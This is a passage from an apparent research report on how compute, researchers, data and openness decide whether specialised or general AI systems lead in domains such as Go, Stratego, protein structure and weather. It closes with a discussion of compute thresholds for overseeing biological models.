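It seems to matter more whether the same task keeps coming back.

| Domain | Fast simulator or checker | Same rules each time | Strongest systems |
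|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go, Stratego | Yes | Yes | Specialised |
| Pokémon battles | Yes | Yes | Specialised |
| Protein structure | No | Yes | Specialised |
| Olympiad geometry | Yes | Mostly | Specialised systems solve all of IMO-30 |
| Research mathematics | For formal proofs | No | General |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Partly, from the examples | No | General |

Every game of Go has the same rules, and every protein follows the same physics, so what a program learns from one example helps with the next. A specialist organisation can get those examples from a simulator, as in Go, or from a public archive, as with proteins. But each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has a new rule, and research problems in mathematics draw on many different subjects. Broad training helps more with these problems, and only a few companies can afford to provide it.

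Geometry supports this explanation. It has the most limited set of objects and rules of any branch of olympiad mathematics, and hand-written methods have done best there. The *Pokémon Emerald* race also fits. The game's rules are fixed, but players face many unfamiliar situations, and the winning team combined a general model with a specialist.

The table has only a few rows, and the explanation was proposed after the results were known. It would be hard to defend if a general model beat Stockfish without using a chess engine, or if a small specialised network took the lead on ARC-AGI-2.

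## What insight costs to find, and which organisations can reach the frontier

Specialised systems still lead in many narrow domains, and some cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Such figures usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. If good ideas take a lot of compute to find, the organisations with the most chips will tend to find the most ideas, and the price of the final run will understate what it takes to lead.

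### The experiments behind a final run

Companies rarely disclose how much compute their research uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three AI companies divided their budgets. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
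|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. These shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's figure for final runs comes from a guess about one video model. Excluding its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

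These companies mostly build general models, and developers of narrow systems have disclosed much less. The best figure is still for the poker program Libratus, which used more than half of its computing for experiments and evaluation. DeepMind's papers give no such figure for AlphaFold 2 or DeepNash. If the shares in the table also applied to Stratego, all the compute behind Ataraxos would have cost between $35,000 and $83,000, and all that behind DeepNash between $13 million and $47 million. Nobody has checked whether they do, but a university research grant could cover even ten times the price of Ataraxos's final run.

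### When researchers can replace compute

A group with few chips could try to make up for the shortage with more or better researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or design small ones that predict the results of large ones. This won't help if the only way to test an idea is a full-sized training run.

Economists describe the two possibilities with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

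F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is research compute, L is researchers' work, F is the research effort they produce together, and γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits F.

If γ is 0.5, the formula becomes (0.5√K + 0.5√L)² when σ = 2 and 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L) when σ = 0.5. Suppose a large laboratory has 100 units of each input and a university has only one unit of compute.

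| | Compute | Researchers | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| University | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| University with the laboratory's staff | 1 | 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| University with 3.6 times the laboratory's staff | 1 | 361 | 100 | 1.99 |

The university can match the laboratory by hiring enough researchers if they substitute easily for compute. Otherwise, it can never get above 2, however many it hires.

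Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips, which depends on the same substitution. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

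where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. The estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute replace each other easily.

They then measured research compute instead as the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, and the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

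The two answers differ because a calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while a full-sized experiment became more expensive as models grew. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If its price is measured per calculation, they were replacing people with something cheaper, but if it is measured per experiment, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

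The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of possible experiments, so the estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. Cheryl Wu's later work with Denain suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, not a third as much. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimate if it stays constant, but nobody knows whether it did. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which presents a later model, also leaves open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold research back.

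In a narrow domain, a full-sized experiment can be very cheap. A group with $100,000 for compute could repeat Ataraxos's final training about 12 times, but could not train DeepNash once. An efficient method therefore makes the next one cheaper to find. Small experiments can save even more if their results predict those of large ones, as Jones's experiments on small Hex boards did. A university with far too little compute to test ideas for language models may have plenty to test ideas for a board game.

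### What past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined the experiments behind 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their language models. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half, though not always the same innovations, needed no more than eight H100 GPUs.

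Training all the networks for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly five times OpenAI's estimate for the transformer alone. A single H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed could do this in 28 hours. The same chip would need about 18 days for the work behind FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, took almost no calculation, but testing it required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

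These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, so the real totals were higher. This makes little difference to the conclusion for the transformer, because even if its inventors had used a hundred times as much compute on failures, one H100 could do all the work in about four months.

The cost of finding new ideas is rising. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028. Epoch AI puts the cost of a training run that size in the high millions of dollars. Proving that an idea still works at full scale can cost much more than the first experiments.

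Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) casts doubt on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can invent better methods faster. It notes that Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The pay gap suggests that the leaders' record may come from their ability to hire the researchers who make these discoveries. Google's large supply of chips can't explain its discovery of the transformer, which needed only eight GPUs.

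Barnett's examples and Epoch AI's comparison of rich and poor laboratories all concern language models. Whitfill and Wu use data going back to DeepMind's years of work on Go, but give no separate estimate for narrow systems. The evidence on games is a handful of cases, which suggest that insight came from cheap experiments and expert researchers.

### What each kind of organisation has achieved

| Organisation | Leading results | What it relied on |
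|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | First to beat top professionals at Go; won the 2020 protein contest; beat the Dota 2 champions; lead in research mathematics | Thousands of chips, large specialist teams, public protein data |
| Universities | First to beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker; best Stratego program | A public supercomputer or a few GPUs, published research, ties to researchers at large laboratories |
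| Small firms and individuals | KataGo in Go; Keisler's weather model; Aureka's OpenDDE in protein structure | Published methods, public data, sometimes a richer company's computers |
| Volunteer projects | Stockfish leads in chess; Leela Chess Zero narrowly beat it in 2020 | Donated computing, open code, ideas from DeepMind and shogi programmers |
| Public bodies | ECMWF's official AI forecasts; a share of several first places in the 2026 protein contest | Decades of records, supercomputers, published model designs |

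Volunteers can contribute a lot when a project splits into small, independent jobs, as self-play does. Tanksley and Wunsch say attempts to copy AlphaGo made no progress after its 2016 match and advanced quickly only when AlphaGo Zero removed the need for a large collection of human games.

Small groups have led where they had either a fast simulator or public data, methods to build on, and a training run they could afford. The following cases suggest how much each matters.

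| Case | Fast simulator or public data | Methods to build on | Affordable final run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2017 | Yes | Partly | No | DeepMind was first |
| Go, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | KataGo overtook Facebook's program |
| Dota 2, 2019 | No | Yes | No | OpenAI was first, and no small group is known to have matched it |
| Protein structure, 2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | DeepMind won |
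| Weather, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keisler was early, then large companies overtook him |
| Stratego, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A university group beat the best human player |

The methods do not have to come from a rival. University poker researchers had spent years developing their own.

A clear measure of success is just as necessary. Without it, a group can't tell which experiments worked or convince others that it is ahead. All the cases in the table had such a measure, though weather forecasters still disagree about which errors matter most.

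Skilled people are harder to count, but Darkforest's tiny team and the long experience behind Ataraxos suggest that they matter a great deal.

A small group that meets these conditions can compete, but it may not win or keep its lead, as the protein and weather cases illustrate.

### Industry's share and the gap in computing

Companies dominate the best-known count of important AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies built 87. Universities built one alone and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42.

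Epoch AI chooses these models by hand, looking for record results, historical importance or many citations, so its list is incomplete. Stanford HAI finds that most scientific models, by contrast, come from universities and government institutions, although companies lead in weather and climate.

In biology, Epoch AI found 1,196 models released since September 2024, and universities built most of them. Companies were more prominent among the 72 it considered notable. Part of this difference comes from how Epoch AI selected the notable models, because a model could qualify through its developer's reputation and the group includes general language models. The count also misses models that drug companies do not release.

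Leading AI companies have far larger computing budgets than universities. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This report has no equally recent figure for universities as a whole, but single projects illustrate the difference. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100s or their equivalent, and Ataraxos trained on 16, about a millionth of that. OpenAI's 2026 budget would pay for about six million training runs like Ataraxos's.

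Universities can't train the strongest general models because they have far less money than the largest AI developers. In a narrow domain, that gap matters only if a richer organisation chooses to spend money there and knows how to turn it into better results. In genomics, for example, a 200-million-parameter model called GPN-Star has outperformed one with 40 billion parameters, according to Stanford HAI.

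### If laboratories publish less

Most small groups in these cases built on methods that others had published, so they would suffer if large laboratories stopped sharing. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four. In 2020, about half of notable models had open training code.

Drug discovery is moving the same way. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the nuclear and biological security organisation NTI, notes that Isomorphic Labs credits IsoDDE's gains to data and methods the company has not made public. Boltz, whose first model came from MIT researchers, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's private data. OpenFold released all its training data, but NTI doesn't think this is typical. Biology as a whole is still fairly open. Developers released code for running 58% of the models in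 Epoch AI's survey and shared the training data for 46%.

Denain and Wu's figures suggest roughly how much secrecy could add to a follower's spending. If final runs take between a tenth and a quarter of the research budget, a group that knew exactly which ideas worked could save up to 75–90% of that budget. In practice the saving is smaller. MiniMax and Z.ai can learn from the leaders, yet both still spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

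Secrecy is rarely complete, though. An outline of AlphaFold 2 was enough for Baker's group to come close to its accuracy with RoseTTAFold. By Epoch AI's estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80 out of 100 on a measure of how accurately it predicted a protein's overall shape, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

Distillation can also help a follower. Epoch AI estimates that it reduces the compute a language-model developer needs severalfold, though probably less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills. The reduction can be much larger for one narrow skill, and was several orders of magnitude on a set of mathematics problems. A model's owner can prevent distillation by keeping the model private, as Isomorphic does with IsoDDE.

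A general decline in sharing would hurt large laboratories less than small groups, especially if universities kept publishing. The large laboratories could still test ideas from academic papers on far more hardware than small groups have, while keeping their own improvements private.

### Using training compute to identify risky narrow systems

Some rules use training compute to decide which AI systems need oversight. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because such models might help someone design a dangerous virus or toxin. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea of a lower threshold for biology persisted.

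The cases here show that a capable narrow system could easily stay below such a limit. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a thirtieth of 10²³. Better methods reduce the requirement further. If biological models became more efficient by the same factor as Stratego programs did between DeepNash and Ataraxos, the successor to a model at the limit would need fewer than 2 × 10²¹ operations.

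Lowering the limit to 10²¹ operations would cover AlphaFold 2, but one H100 can do that much calculation in about a month, so the rule would also cover many harmless university projects. Developers could avoid the limit by adapting an existing model, which takes much less calculation than training a new one. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's biology survey started this way, so a rule would at least have to count the compute used to train the original model.

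Compute only partly explains performance, even for language models. Mertens and colleagues found that it accounted for 32% of the differences in test scores across all 809 models in their study, and 45% among those from major developers. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does.

There is still a good case for compute limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that spending on compute has reliably made frontier models more capable, and that more compute lets researchers test more ideas. Developers can also estimate the size of a training run before there is a model whose abilities they can test. In biology, *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?* (Orvieto, 2026) notes that scientific models get better at their general training task with more compute and data, though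 this doesn't necessarily help with a particular application.

These arguments support using a limit as an easy way to find the largest models and test them first, but not treating every model below it as safe. Barnett's results suggest that rules restricting research compute have a similar weakness, because even a cap of eight H100s would have allowed about half of the innovations he studied. He recommends combining such caps with other measures.

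For biological models, the training data may be a better warning sign than the number of operations. A model trained on viruses that infect humans deserves attention even if it is small. The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, two large biological models, removed some viral sequences from the training data for this reason. But anyone who has the missing sequences can download such a model and train it on them for a small fraction of the original cost.
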